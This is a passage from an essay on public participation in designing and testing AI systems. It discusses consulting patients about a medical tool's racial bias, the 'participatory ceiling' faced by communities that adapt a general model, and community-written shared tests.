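People without technical training may ask for something impossible, such as proof that a system never fails. That is a good reason to include engineers in the consultation, but a weaker reason to exclude patients. The race requirement was hard for patients to rate because it referred to "prediction bias". The team could have asked instead, "Should your doctor use this software on you if nobody has checked how well it works for people of your race?" Patients can answer that question, and their views would have helped the experts choose between collecting more data, restricting the software's use and accepting the risk.

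Professionals also struggle to specify what an AI system should do. In *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2023) list recurring problems reported in earlier research, including vague requirements and the difficulty of defining a pedestrian for a self-driving car. People who use wheelchairs or push prams could help with that definition, even if they know nothing about image recognition.

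### Models that affect nearly everyone

The developer of a chatbot with a billion users has no community to invite to a workshop. Elmqvist and colleagues accept that no community process can overcome the cost and scale of training the largest models. They propose that people take part when a school, clinic or newspaper adapts a general model to its own work. At that stage it's clear who the affected people are, and they can influence the data, the instructions and the rules for using the system.

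This reply has a serious limit, because the people adapting a model inherit its faults. A clinic that finds a chatbot less safe in Khmer than in English can't retrain the model, much like a city that has bought a finished system. Elmqvist and colleagues cite work by Suresh and others, who call this limit on community control a "participatory ceiling".

Shared tests could avoid part of the problem. If communities wrote the test cases and judged the answers, a developer could run the same tests on every new version without consulting a billion people. IMDA plans to turn the results of its first challenge into such tests. Somebody would have to pay for the tests and keep them up to date, and the developer would have to agree to act on a bad result. Young and others, also cited by Elmqvist and colleagues, argue that participation on this scale needs investment comparable to what allowed commercial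 AI to grow.
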